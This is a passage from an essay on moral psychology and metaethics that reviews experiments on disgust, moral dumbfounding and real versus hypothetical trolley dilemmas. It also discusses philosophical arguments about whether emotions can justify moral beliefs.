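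Prinz and Angelika Seidel used sounds to provoke emotions. People who listened to someone vomiting judged "purity" offences, acts that people regard as degrading the body or soul, more harshly, but not other offences. An irritating noise, meant to cause anger, made people harsher about harm and unfairness but not about impurity. This result fits Prinz's view of which emotions go with which offences, and would be hard to explain if any bad mood made people harsher about everything.

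### Larger samples

In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 experiments, many of them unpublished, with about 5,000 participants in all. On average, disgust made verdicts harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 53% of the time.

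Even this estimate may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. The average effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. When Landy and Goodwin used a statistical method to correct for missing studies, the estimate was −0.01. This corrected figure is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about what the missing studies would have found, but there is little sign of a large effect anywhere in these data.

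Landy and Goodwin also describe some individual studies that found no effect. Schnall and two colleagues had reported that people who washed their hands after a disgusting film clip judged less harshly than people who did not. Another team repeated the experiment with enough participants to be 99% likely to detect an effect of the original size, and found no difference. Other researchers trained people to feel disgust at the word "part", much as Wheatley and Haidt had done with hypnosis. The participants did not rate stories containing the word more harshly.

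Bad tastes and smells seemed to have the strongest effects in the meta-analysis, so a study of taste by Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz was a good one to repeat. In 2011 they had 57 people drink a bitter herbal mixture, fruit punch or water while judging Wheatley and Haidt's stories. People who drank the bitter mixture judged much more harshly than the water drinkers, by 1.09 standard deviations. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated this in 11 studies with 1,137 participants. The bitter drink did disgust people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness on average, compared with 1.4 for water. But the average wrongness ratings were 70.7 for the bitter drink, 68.9 for water and 71.3 for fruit punch, and the punch drinkers should not have been the harshest if disgust made people harsher.

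A more recent experiment did find an effect of smell. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 Chinese students judge the same six acts in three sessions, with a fishy smell, a strawberry smell or plain water. The students condemned harmful acts, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more severely with the fishy smell than with the strawberry smell, but the smells did not affect their verdicts on purity offences such as drinking urine. This pattern is nearly the opposite of what Seidel and Prinz found with the vomiting sound. The researchers also tested 93 children aged three to six and found an effect only in the four-to-five-year-olds. Because the groups were small and the patterns inconsistent, these results do little to offset the replication by Ghelfi and colleagues.

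The larger body of evidence suggests that disgust unrelated to what is being judged has little or no effect on most people's moral verdicts. Some researchers have replicated and extended Schnall's findings on disgust, as her University of Cambridge laboratory mentions on its page *Emotions and Morality*.

### Feelings that are not about the act

All these experiments used incidental emotion, meaning emotion that does not come from the case being judged. May treats their weak results as evidence against sentimentalism. But sentimentalists who accept the constitution claim are talking about integral emotion, which the case itself arouses. Suppose Nina is indignant at what Karl did, which was to reveal his friend's depression to get his job. If she also smells rotten fish while reading about it, her disgust is directed at the smell. Neither Prinz nor Kauppinen has to say that this disgust is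 part of how Karl's act seems to her.

The smell would probably affect her verdict only if she mistook her disgust at the fish for a reaction to Karl. Some results fit this explanation. In one experiment that Landy and Goodwin describe, disgust made people harsher only if they were poor at telling their own emotions apart. Schnall and colleagues found no effect in a pilot study in which people put an arm into a disgusting goo, and suggested that the goo was too obviously the source of the participants' disgust.

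So even a large effect of bad smells would have been weak support for the constitution claim, because Eggers's rival theory also predicts that people sometimes treat their feelings as information about an act. For the same reason, the absence of an effect is only weak evidence against the claim. It might only mean that people are good at identifying the source of their disgust.

Using disgust creates another problem. Landy and Goodwin explain that researchers favoured it because people can feel disgust without thinking that anyone has done wrong, whereas anger usually involves the thought of an offence. Disgust therefore allows a cleaner test of whether feeling alone affects verdicts. But that independence also makes disgust a poor candidate for what most moral judgments consist of. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, anger was more strongly associated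 with judgments of immorality than any other negative emotion was. Disgust was associated mainly with signs of possible infection, even in morally good acts, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets.

### Changing the emotion that the act arouses

Changing people's emotional reactions to the acts themselves would be more informative. The simplest studies only measure whether emotions and verdicts are correlated. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes studies in which people read about disgusting or disrespectful acts that harmed nobody, such as cleaning a bathroom with a cut-up national flag. Participants' negative feelings predicted their moral verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did.

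In other cases, however, Edward Royzman and his colleagues have found that beliefs about harm predict moral verdicts better than emotions do. In one study, participants judged situations in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Their beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their verdicts better than the strength of their disgust and sympathy did. In another, beliefs about whether anyone was negatively affected predicted verdicts on spitting into a napkin at dinner better than disgust did.

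People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23, so disgust sensitivity accounts for about 5% of the variation in verdicts. But as Emotion Researcher points out, we have little evidence that a lasting tendency to feel an emotion affects verdicts in the same way as feeling it at the time. The influence might also run the other way, since someone with strict moral standards may pay more attention to neighbours who don't clean up after their dogs, and so feel disgusted more often.

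In 2012, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues had some participants practise reappraisal, which means thinking about something upsetting in a way that makes it less upsetting, while watching an emotional film. These participants later reported weaker emotions about disgusting moral cases than people who had simply watched the film, and their weaker emotions were associated with fewer verdicts based on gut reaction. This is closer to the evidence sentimentalists need than any experiment with smells, because the weakened emotions were about the cases themselves. However, someone who calms herself down by thinking "nobody got hurt" has also considered a reason for a milder verdict, and that reason, rather than the weaker emotion, might have changed her mind.

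Drugs can change emotional reactions without giving people new reasons. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effects of serotonin, and asked them about sacrificial dilemmas. The drug made them more likely to call the harmful act forbidden, but only in emotionally charged cases such as the footbridge. Crockett and colleagues concluded that serotonin increases people's aversion to harming others.

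In 2013, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues found that propranolol, a heart drug that dampens bodily arousal, made people less willing to accept harm in personal dilemmas. If arousal makes people reject the push, as Greene's account and the skin-conductance studies suggest, the drug should have had the opposite effect. The result is also a problem for Prinz's bodily theory of emotion. He could reply that the volunteers' reported mood did not change, so the drug may not have weakened the relevant emotions.

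Both drug experiments used only a few dozen volunteers, and neither drug acts on a single emotion. The experiments show that brain chemistry can affect moral verdicts, but they don't show much about whether horror or guilt does. Studies of reappraisal and of patients with vmPFC damage provide better evidence. Together they make it fairly likely that emotions aroused by the act being judged can alter verdicts, which rationalists can also accept.

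### Julie and Mark

Haidt's other main evidence comes from interviews about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once while travelling together. She takes birth control pills and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy asked American students whether this was all right, and an interviewer challenged the reasons of those who said no. Many gave up one reason after another but still insisted the act was wrong, saying things like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He thinks that if these students had no reasons, their verdict must have come from a gut reaction.

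Moral dumbfounding may not be limited to invented stories. Haidt reports on his website that in a study with Matthew Hersh, conservatives were more likely than liberals to become dumbfounded when explaining their views on sexual morality.

Railton thought people might have reasons they couldn't put into words, but Eggers thinks at least some of the students stated theirs and the interviewer refused to accept them. In one transcript, a student worries that Julie might have a disabled child. The interviewer says the couple's precautions make pregnancy impossible, and the student replies that "the safest sex is abstinence". The student seems to still think the risk is too high. Other students may have stuck to their verdict because they felt tricked or embarrassed. Eggers suggests having a new interviewer question the same people later to see whether they have changed their minds.

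Royzman and two colleagues tested the reason-based explanation in 2015. Many participants did not believe the story's claim that the sex would turn out to be harmless, and others thought that breaking a moral rule was wrong in itself. Once the researchers excluded people who held either view, hardly anyone condemned the act without a reason. In 2019, Matthew Stanley and colleagues found that people judged such acts more wrong the more they thought the acts had been likely to cause harm. Drawing attention to harms that could have occurred also made verdicts harsher. Risk is an ordinary reason to condemn an act, since we also condemn drunk drivers who get home without hitting anyone.

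In 2020, Cillian McHugh and colleagues defended the claim that dumbfounding occurs. They objected that a person who agrees with a reason offered by an experimenter may not have based her verdict on it. They therefore counted a reason as hers only if she had also mentioned it without prompting, and in two of their studies they checked whether she applied it consistently in other situations. By this standard, a good number of people were dumbfounded. Their objection is sound, but their standard seems too strict. Like the native speaker in Mikhail's comparison, a person may follow a rule that she can't state or doesn't apply consistently.

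Even if dumbfounding is common, it does not show that the verdict came from emotion. Huemer thinks moral intuitions do not rest on further reasons, so he would expect people to run out of reasons at some point. Most of us would also struggle to say why one thing cannot be both longer and shorter than another, and no one thinks that judgment comes from emotion.

### Can a feeling be enough by itself?

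Dumbfounding is also weak evidence that an emotion alone can produce a verdict. As Eggers notes, the interviewers asked for a verdict and counted only the answer. Some students might have felt revulsion at Julie and Mark without judging them until the interviewers asked.

Wheatley and Haidt came closer to testing this with a story that contains no wrongdoing. Dan, a student council representative, schedules discussions and picks topics that will appeal to both professors and students. The researchers expected people to ignore their disgust. On average, participants rated the wrongness of Dan's conduct at 2.7 out of 100 when the story lacked the hypnotic word and 14.0 when it included the word. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something", and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob".

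A rating of 14 is very close to "not at all morally wrong". Perhaps a few participants condemned Dan strongly and most did not condemn him at all, or many became slightly suspicious of him. Either way, disgust was not enough to make most of them condemn him. Those who did condemn him may have come to believe something bad about him, such as that he was scheming. Wheatley and Haidt treat these beliefs as excuses made up afterwards, but the disgust could have led to the belief, which then led to the verdict.

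We also have everyday evidence that disgust alone does not produce moral judgments, since people can find soiled sheets disgusting without condemning the nurse who changes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for Haidt's model, which traces moral judgments to quick reactions of liking and disliking. It objects that the model does not explain why we regard only some of the things we dislike as wrong.

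Prinz can again reply that the emotion must come from a moral sentiment, but that version of the claim is very hard to test. To make the onlooker angry through her rule against stealing, an experimenter must convince her that someone has stolen something. If she then judges that the thief did wrong, a rationalist can say she inferred this from the theft and the rule, and that her anger was not needed.

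## Moral verdicts in hypothetical, real and emotionally distant cases

Nearly all the verdicts in these experiments were about imaginary people. Questionnaires differ from real life in several ways, and a sceptic who doubts that such verdicts show much about how people judge when somebody could really get hurt is conflating these differences.

Suppose a woman on a train sees a man slip his hand into a sleeping passenger's bag. The case is real for her but hypothetical for someone who reads about it in a survey. She may judge that she ought to shout and still choose to look out of the window, so judging differs from choosing. When she says "that's wrong", her judgment is engaged if she means it and detached if she is only reporting what the other passengers would condemn.

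These differences can occur separately. Jurors judge real events without having to do anything about them at the time. A survey that asks "Would you push the man?" asks for a choice in an imagined case. Experiments that compare "hypothetical" with "real" morality often change more than one of these factors at once, which makes their results hard to interpret.

### Saying "wrong" without endorsing it

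The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that moral judgments are prescriptions. On his view, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something accepts an instruction to do it, and she will do it if she can. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he therefore had to explain why some people say "I ought to" and then do nothing. One explanation was that they use "ought" as if it were in inverted commas. A man who says that he ought to visit his new neighbours may mean only that people in his street expect such visits. He is then describing a local standard without prescribing anything, even to himself. Hare also allowed that such a man might be reporting a feeling of obligation left over from his upbringing, which is also not a prescription.

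The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described another way to use moral words without endorsing the judgment they express. A meat-eater at a dinner party might warn a vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't have the soup, it's made with beef stock." He doesn't think eating the soup is wrong. But he isn't reporting anybody's opinion either, since he may be the only guest who knows about the stock. He is speaking from his friend's point of view without sharing it. Raz called such statements detached and thought lawyers often make them. A solicitor can tell her client what he must do under a law she thinks nobody has any reason to obey.

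A sentimentalist can't dismiss every calm moral verdict as one or the other of these, because people can endorse a verdict without being moved by it. The meat-eater can add "though I see nothing wrong with it myself", and Hare's man can add that the custom is silly. But if the bored auditor added that she saw nothing wrong with defrauding pensioners, she would be taking back her verdict. She is also prepared to defend it and to report the scheme, even while bored. Conversely, a barrister may argue with real passion for a position she doesn't hold.

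Hare's theory doesn't help the sentimentalist here either, because he judges whether a moral judgment is sincere by what the person is prepared to do, whatever she feels. Someone who calmly reports a fraud, even though doing so harms her own interests, easily passes this test.

But a sincere verdict may still not be the speaker's own. A man brought up to think it wrong to work on Sundays may sincerely say so, then find that he doesn't object when his neighbour mows the lawn one Sunday. He was repeating his parents' verdict without knowing it. To find this out, we would have to know what else he would say and do, and a survey with one question per case doesn't collect that information. A student who answers that pushing the heavy man is "appropriate" may just be repeating the utilitarianism she learned about last week.

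### Money against another person's pain

The best-known comparison of real and imagined choices set self-interest against harm to someone else. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people £20 and told them that a volunteer they had just met would receive 20 electric shocks. Paying £1 cancelled a shock and paying less weakened it. Participants knew they could keep whatever money was left, multiplied by up to ten. They watched the volunteer's hand on what they thought was a live video link, but the volunteer was working for the researchers, who had filmed the shocks earlier. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

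People in the real version of the experiment kept £12.52 on average, while those who imagined it said they would keep £1.53. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 other people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would do less harm if the shocks were real.

Part of the gap may come from how the two groups answered. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it and let the volunteer be shocked. The average amount kept, £1.53, is about what would result if two of the 26 kept everything and the rest kept nothing. In the real version, people could compromise by paying, say, 40p a round, and everyone kept something.

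FeldmanHall and colleagues also tried more detailed versions in which the money and shocks were still imaginary. The more closely a version resembled the real one, the more money people said they would keep. In the closest version, 15 people met the volunteer and felt a mild sample shock, and they said they would keep about as much as people with real money kept. So real money and real pain can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think that a bare description leaves people to rely on the rule against harming others, and that a richer setting strengthens other motives. The sample shock may also have reassured people, since participants in the real version rated its pain at only 3.25 out of 10.

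This experiment is about choice under temptation. Someone who kept £12 may have thought in every round that she was doing wrong, but the researchers did not ask. The result is evidence against the idea that moral judgments reliably control what people do, but Hume's argument from motivation requires only that such judgments have some influence. The result also doesn't show how feeling affects "utilitarian" answers, since a utilitarian would be unlikely to recommend hurting a stranger for £12.

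### Shocks to mice and to people

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a choice that offered students no personal gain. They showed 192 students two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one containing five mice and the other a single mouse. The students were told that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse, though no mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

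In the imagined version, 34% chose to let the five mice be shocked, compared with 16% in the laboratory. Both groups were deciding what to do, so this comparison isolates the effect of facing a real case better than the comparison involving money. It is still imperfect, because the students in the laboratory were on average 55% sure that there would be no shocks, though most of them felt very uncomfortable.

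The students had also rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in ten ordinary dilemmas. These ratings predicted what people said they would do about imaginary mice (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no connection), but did not significantly predict what people did with real ones (1.35). The connection might have been just as strong with real mice, because the data are compatible with an odds ratio of up to about 2.7, although the researchers' Bayesian analysis favoured no connection by between five and six to one. Many readers have therefore gone too far in concluding that answers to trolley problems do not predict behaviour at all.

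Students who rated sacrifice as more appropriate in the questionnaire did have fewer doubts about their decision in the real case and felt less uncomfortable making it. This fits sentimentalism fairly well, since it suggests the questionnaire measured something about how sacrifice strikes people, even if it didn't measure what they would do. But a rationalist can reply that people who think sacrifice is right have less reason to feel uncomfortable.

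Students with more empathy for mice felt more uncomfortable, but they were no more or less likely to press the button. This is a reason not to infer a person's feelings from her choice. Quinlan and Cohen use the same experiment to illustrate their objection to inferring people's reasoning from their answers.

None of this shows whether the students thought that shocking the single mouse was wrong. To learn how people judge real cases, researchers have to ask for a verdict on something that is really happening. Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared real and hypothetical trolley problems before Bostyn did. In one of their earlier papers, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), they had people judge decisions that were really being made in the laboratory. They also found that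 moving an imagined case to a more familiar setting could reverse how verdicts depended on the agent's role.

Bostyn's group has since run the experiment with people instead of mice as the victims. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes two studies with 794 participants, who had to decide whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. The victims were working with the researchers, but this time the shocks were real. To redirect the shock, a participant had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder.

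This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict behaviour, moderately according to the abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Either way, the earlier failure to find a connection now seems less likely to hold for trolley problems in general.

The participants' reasons are more revealing than the correlation. One left the pair to be shocked because the third person was "already unlucky to be sitting alone", while the other two had each other. Another did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Some of the refusals came from sympathy with the person who was alone, though a researcher who saw only the choices might have attributed them to horror at harming someone.

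Physical closeness made no significant difference to choices in this research, although it should matter if horror at contact drives refusals. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), however, reports in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* that people who feel physically closer to a potential victim are less willing to sacrifice that person. The results may not conflict, because feeling close to someone isn't the same as standing close to them.

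People also don't seem to consistently favor either ends or means. *Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024) included a trolley dilemma with real stakes among six experimental games. Depending on the game, between 20% and 44% of choices went against the better outcome. But people's choices in the trolley game did not predict their choices in the other games that set ends against means. We would expect more consistency if a general aversion to harmful means explained the refusals.

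### The footbridge in virtual reality

Staging the footbridge case for real would be unethical, so researchers have simulated it. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave 20 students a headset and a joystick. Each student stood on a virtual bridge behind a large man while a trolley approached five people, who shouted for help. Another 20 students read the case instead. In virtual reality, 70% of the students pushed the man, whereas 20% of the readers called pushing morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, 63% pushed in virtual reality, while 10% of the readers found pushing acceptable.

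This result is the opposite of what we would expect if stronger feelings make people refuse to push. Heart rates rose by about five beats a minute in the virtual footbridge case and hardly changed in students who read about it. Yet people whose heart rates rose more were neither more nor less likely to push. This last result is not very informative, because the second heart-rate reading came only after people had watched somebody die.

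There are also reasons to be cautious about the 70% figure. A voice in the simulation told people that they could save the five by pushing the man, and that if they were going to do it, they should do it now. Perhaps some people pushed because they took this strong hint to mean that pushing was the point of the exercise. In the repeat experiment, the people with headsets happened to score higher on psychopathy than the readers did. Someone who pushed the virtual man might well have said afterwards that it was wrong, but the researchers asked only the readers whether pushing was acceptable.

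Other teams have found smaller gaps. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review by Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), describes a footbridge study of 107 people in which 43% pushed in virtual reality, compared with 31% of those who read the case. The other footbridge studies in the review that made this comparison also found more pushing in virtual reality, but the size of the gap varies widely.

Studies of the switch case have given conflicting results about arousal. Navarrete and colleagues tested 293 people in virtual reality and found that those who were more aroused were less likely to sacrifice the one person, as Greene's account predicts. Patil and colleagues (2014) had 40 people respond to both text and a simulation. In the simulation, 95% of responses were utilitarian, compared with 76% for text. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* notes that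 Patil's participants were also more aroused by the simulation, which seems to contradict Navarrete's result.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Navarrete's comes from comparing people with each other, while Patil's comes from comparing simulation and text versions of a case. A simulation might make everyone more aroused and more willing to act, even if the most aroused people were the least willing. But Pucci and Gagliardi also list Patil's study as linking higher arousal to more utilitarian choices, so some disagreement probably remains.

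### Judging in a foreign language

In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) found that people gave substantially more utilitarian answers when they read a dilemma in a foreign language than when they read it in their own, although the imagined case and the question were the same. Their explanation was that a foreign language arouses weaker emotions. This is an intuitive idea, since many people find that swearing in a second language feels milder.

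*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* tested this explanation in three studies, which asked for moral judgments as well as choices. Using a foreign language again made people more willing to endorse the push, with an average effect of 0.52, which the researchers describe as intermediate. It had no such effect in the switch case. But people reported weaker emotions about both cases in the foreign language, and this weakening did not statistically explain the change in their answers about the push.

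Costa and colleagues could reply that self-reports are a crude measure of emotion, so a real influence might not show up. They could also say that in the switch case, a foreign language weakens both concern for the five and reluctance to kill the one, and the two effects cancel out. That is possible, but then we can no longer predict more utilitarian answers from weaker emotion unless we know which emotion weakened.

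Another possible explanation is that most people learned "don't hurt others" in their first language, so a foreign language may bring the rule to mind less readily. Poor understanding could also explain the effect, but it doesn't fit the pattern very well. If confused readers answered more or less at random, approval of the push would rise, since most people normally reject it, but approval of throwing the switch should fall.

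The foreign-language effect may be too small to need much explanation. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports a meta-analysis that found the effect only in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, where it fell below the usual threshold for a "small" effect.

The foreign-language effect at least concerns judgment, unlike most of the real-stakes experiments. This kind of emotional distance is not detachment in Raz's sense. A Spanish speaker who reads the footbridge case in English and says that pushing is acceptable may feel little, but she is still giving her own moral view, not speaking from a point of view she need not share.

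### Feeling for the one and feeling for the five

Stronger emotion does not always make people less utilitarian. Weaker emotion seems to go with utilitarian answers in patients with vmPFC damage, and perhaps in people who read in a foreign language. But the studies with simulations and mice suggest that people also become more utilitarian when a case is more vivid. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* notes that people are also more willing to break a moral rule in a believable dilemma than in a far-fetched one.

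The most likely reason is that people can feel for everyone involved. A short text about a footbridge describes the push in some detail but only mentions the five workmen, while in the simulation they are visible and shouting. Francis and colleagues explain their results with Fiery Cushman's theory that we attach value both to actions, such as pushing, and to outcomes, such as five deaths, and that emotion plays a part in both. A vivid simulation may make the outcome of doing nothing seem much worse while adding less to the horror of the push.

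One experiment in Pucci and Gagliardi's review supports this more directly. Researchers showed some participants images of pain and others images without pain. The first group made utilitarian choices 40% of the time, and the second group 20%. If sympathy only made people recoil from harming the one person, the first group should have made fewer utilitarian choices than the second.

This explanation can fit almost any choice people make. Whether they push the man or refuse, its defenders can say they felt more for whoever they saved. To test it, researchers would have to separately measure how upset people are about pushing the man and about letting the five die before they choose, then see whether the difference predicts what they do. Overall heart rate or sweating can't show which of the two is upsetting them.

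Researchers would also have to ask whether the push seems wrong. On Kauppinen's view, a woman on the virtual bridge may have two intuitions at once, because horror presents the push as wrong and distress presents standing by as wrong. If she pushes, her distress may have moved her more strongly, but the push may still have seemed as wrong to her as it does to someone who refuses.

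## Whether emotional intuitions are evidence

If both pushing the man and letting the five die seem wrong to the woman on the virtual bridge, she may ask whether either impression gives her a reason to believe anything. Kauppinen thinks that each can. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If something appears to a person to be so, she has some justification for believing it, unless she has sufficient reason to doubt the appearance.
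2. When she has a moral emotion, an act appears to her to be right or wrong.
3. So her moral emotions give her some justification for moral beliefs, unless she has sufficient reason to doubt them.
4. If she responds from Hume's common point of view, the usual reasons for doubt do not apply.
5. So an emotion she has from that point of view gives her some justification for the matching belief.

Kauppinen's first premise is a general principle about evidence, which he calls epistemic liberalism, and his second is that emotions are how wrongness appears to us. Huemer defends a version of the first premise called phenomenal conservatism, and James Pryor defends one called dogmatism. Suppose a walker in the woods vividly seems to see a bear in front of her and has no reason to distrust her eyes. Kauppinen says that nobody could fault her for giving this some credence, even if she has never checked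 that her eyesight is reliable. Merely wishing or imagining that there was a bear would not justify the belief.

A person can be blameless for holding a belief without having good evidence for it. Peter Markie's example is a rock that looks like a gold nugget to someone only because he badly wants it to be one. If he doesn't know that his wish affects what he sees, we may not blame him for believing he has found gold, but it is doubtful that the rock's appearance gives him any evidence of it. Emotions raise the same worry because they depend on what we care about. For example, the owner of an old vase is sad when it breaks only if she wanted to keep it.

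A defender could say that the desires behind an emotion must themselves be justified. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we would then need to justify desires without relying on emotions, so emotions would no longer be the starting point. Mark van Roojen mentions a more modest position, on which an emotion gives enough support for a belief only if the belief also coheres with the person's other beliefs. This fits the weaker of the two roles Kauppinen allows for intuitions, which is to serve as starting points in the search for reflective equilibrium.

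### Five reasons to doubt a moral appearance

Philosophers call a reason to withdraw trust from an appearance a defeater. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong lists five circumstances in which a moral belief needs further support. Kauppinen argues that taking up the common point of view deals with most of them, but he is more convincing about some than about others:

- **The person is partial.** The common point of view removes this defeater by definition, since anyone who occupies it has set aside her own interests and her ties to the people involved.
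- **People disagree, and nobody has independent grounds for thinking that one side is better placed to judge.** Kauppinen says that equally well-placed people will agree because the standpoint is one they can share. This doesn't follow. Two people may both be impartial and well informed, and still respond differently because they have different sentiments.
- **Emotion clouds her judgment.** The standpoint excludes the influence of moods and earlier passions, such as a dislike of foreigners. It can't exclude the horror she feels at the act itself, because that is supposed to be her evidence.
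- **The circumstances are conducive to illusion.** For example, the wording of a case can affect how people respond to it. Kauppinen admits that some such circumstances may remain, but thinks they are no more troubling than visual illusions. However, we know much more about when our eyes deceive us.
- **The belief comes from an unreliable or disreputable source.** Kauppinen gives no separate answer to this one.

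It can also be hard to tell whether one has reached the common point of view. David Lewis says that to find out what we would value in ideal conditions, we should put ourselves in those conditions, "making sure you can tell when you have succeeded". Kauppinen quotes an interview in which T. M. Scanlon thinks about assisted suicide by imagining that he is dying on a battlefield and a medic refuses him morphine because God forbids it. This would make him angry, and he feels similarly indignant at a state that forbids others to help him die.

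Kauppinen considers this a responsible way to think about ethics. But in the passage he quotes, Scanlon imagines only being someone who wants to die. Scanlon could also imagine being a sick woman whose relatives are pressing her to end her life, and feel indignant at a state that doesn't protect her. A person at the common point of view would have to consider both positions, and might feel conflicting emotions.

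### Why we ask for reasons for emotions

If a woman says she sees a dog outside, we don't usually ask her why, but the question is natural if she says she is afraid of it. Michael Brady thinks this difference shows that emotions don't justify beliefs in the way perceptions do. He describes someone who hears a noise downstairs at night and feels afraid. She listens for other noises and tries to think of harmless explanations. It would be paranoid to treat every such fear as sufficient reason to believe she was in danger.

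Brady thinks that emotions hold our attention so that we look for facts that bear on whether they are correct, according to a review of his book *Emotional Insight* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this view, a woman's fear of a burglar leads her to look for evidence of one but is not itself evidence. Brady also thinks that treating her fear as evidence would be circular. If being dangerous means meriting fear, she would be using her fear to show that it is merited.

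Brady also argues, as Deonna and Teroni do, that an emotion gets its justification from the perceptions, beliefs or memories it responds to. If so, emotions resemble judgments more than perceptions, and it is harder to see how moral knowledge could start from them. Robert Cowan replies that an emotion can depend on one justified belief and still give new support to another. For example, suppose Nina is indignant with Karl because he told their manager about Tom's depression. If she had no good reason to believe that Karl did this, her indignation would not justify any belief about him. But believing that Karl revealed the secret is different from believing that he wronged Tom, and Cowan thinks her indignation can justify the second belief.

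This also explains why Nina would defend her verdict by describing what Karl did rather than by mentioning her anger. Her anger draws her attention to his conduct and makes it seem wrong. Cowan's reply answers Brady's point about asking for reasons, but an intellectualist can say that Nina reaches the verdict from the facts through her understanding of friendship, not her anger.

Brogaard and Chudnoff (2016), in *Against Emotional Dogmatism*, argue that emotions cannot justify evaluative beliefs on their own. They compare hearing a siren with seeing an illegally parked car. Someone who hears a siren seems to be aware of what makes it true that a siren is wailing. A parking attendant may see at a glance that a car next to a fire hydrant is illegally parked, but he doesn't see the law that makes it illegal. His eyesight justifies his belief only with the help of what he knows about parking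 laws.

They think that emotions always resemble the attendant's experience in this respect. Someone who fears a snake is aware of the snake and of her own alarm, but the snake is threatening only if it merits her alarm, which depends on what it can do. By the same reasoning, Nina is aware of Karl's conduct and of her anger, but not of whatever makes his conduct merit anger. Jérôme Dokic and Stéphane Lemaire go further and deny that emotions present values to us at all.

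Kauppinen's principle requires only an appearance, so he can reject Brogaard and Chudnoff's stricter standard. But he would then have to say that the attendant gets some justification from the car looking illegally parked, even apart from the attendant's knowledge of the law, and that is hard to believe.

Their other argument is weaker. They suggest that visual experiences can justify beliefs because such experiences do not change with our other beliefs, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows. Emotions are usually more responsive to what we believe. When a sensible Miami resident learns that a hurricane has turned away, it stops seeming to her that she ought to leave. Brogaard and Chudnoff's friend Ethan stays afraid of flying though he knows it is safe, but they attribute this to his irrationality and so don't count it in favour of his fear.

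They can call Ethan irrational because they already know that flying is safe. The convinced utilitarian's horror at the push also persists, but we can't call it irrational without first deciding whether pushing is wrong. Insensitivity to evidence is also an odd thing to count in favour of a source of evidence. Tappolet appeals to the plasticity of our emotional systems to answer the point that we can assess emotions as rational or irrational. If we can retrain a bad emotional habit, its responsiveness may be an advantage.

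### Emotions about acts that we have only heard of or imagined

Ralph Wedgwood raised a different objection. Suppose a mother arrives at a school, sees children pushing her son around, and gets angry. We can explain her anger by what she sees and believes, and by her disposition to get angry at such things. The wrongness of the bullying doesn't seem to cause her anger, whereas a red apple's colour does cause us to see it as red.

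Milona and Naar reply in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases* that we could make the same mistake about sight. When someone looks at the round opening of a jar from above and then from an angle, different patterns of light reach her eyes, but she sees the opening as round both times. The light and her visual system explain what she sees, but so does the roundness, since she would not have seen the opening as round if it had been square. Similarly, the mother would have been angry if the children had pushed her son into the mud or taunted him for being tall. These acts may have in common that they give her reason to help him or retaliate.

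This reply shows that an emotion could detect value, but not that the mother's anger does. The acts also all threaten her son. If she would be just as angry at a teacher who punished him fairly, her anger probably detects threats to him rather than wrongs.

Milona and Naar concede that an emotion based on a belief usually can't directly justify a moral belief, though it can help to support an inference. They use Kendall Walton's comparison between a photograph, which records a scene mechanically, and a drawing, which depends on what the artist believed. In their view, an emotion based on a belief is usually more like a response to a drawing. If Nina knows about Karl's conduct only secondhand, her indignation supports her verdict only if she can also assume something like "when I have the facts right, my anger is a good guide". This concession covers a large share of moral judgments, since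 we only hear or read about most of the acts we judge.

A further problem is that no one in the footbridge case has actually pushed the man, so the wrongness of the push can't cause the reader's horror. Milona and Naar don't want to call her horror an illusion, because indignation at an imagined cruelty seems fitting. They suggest that basic emotions evolved to respond to signs of value, whether we perceive those signs or only imagine them. Critics who appeal to evolution see it as a reason to distrust the horror.

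### Evolution and upbringing

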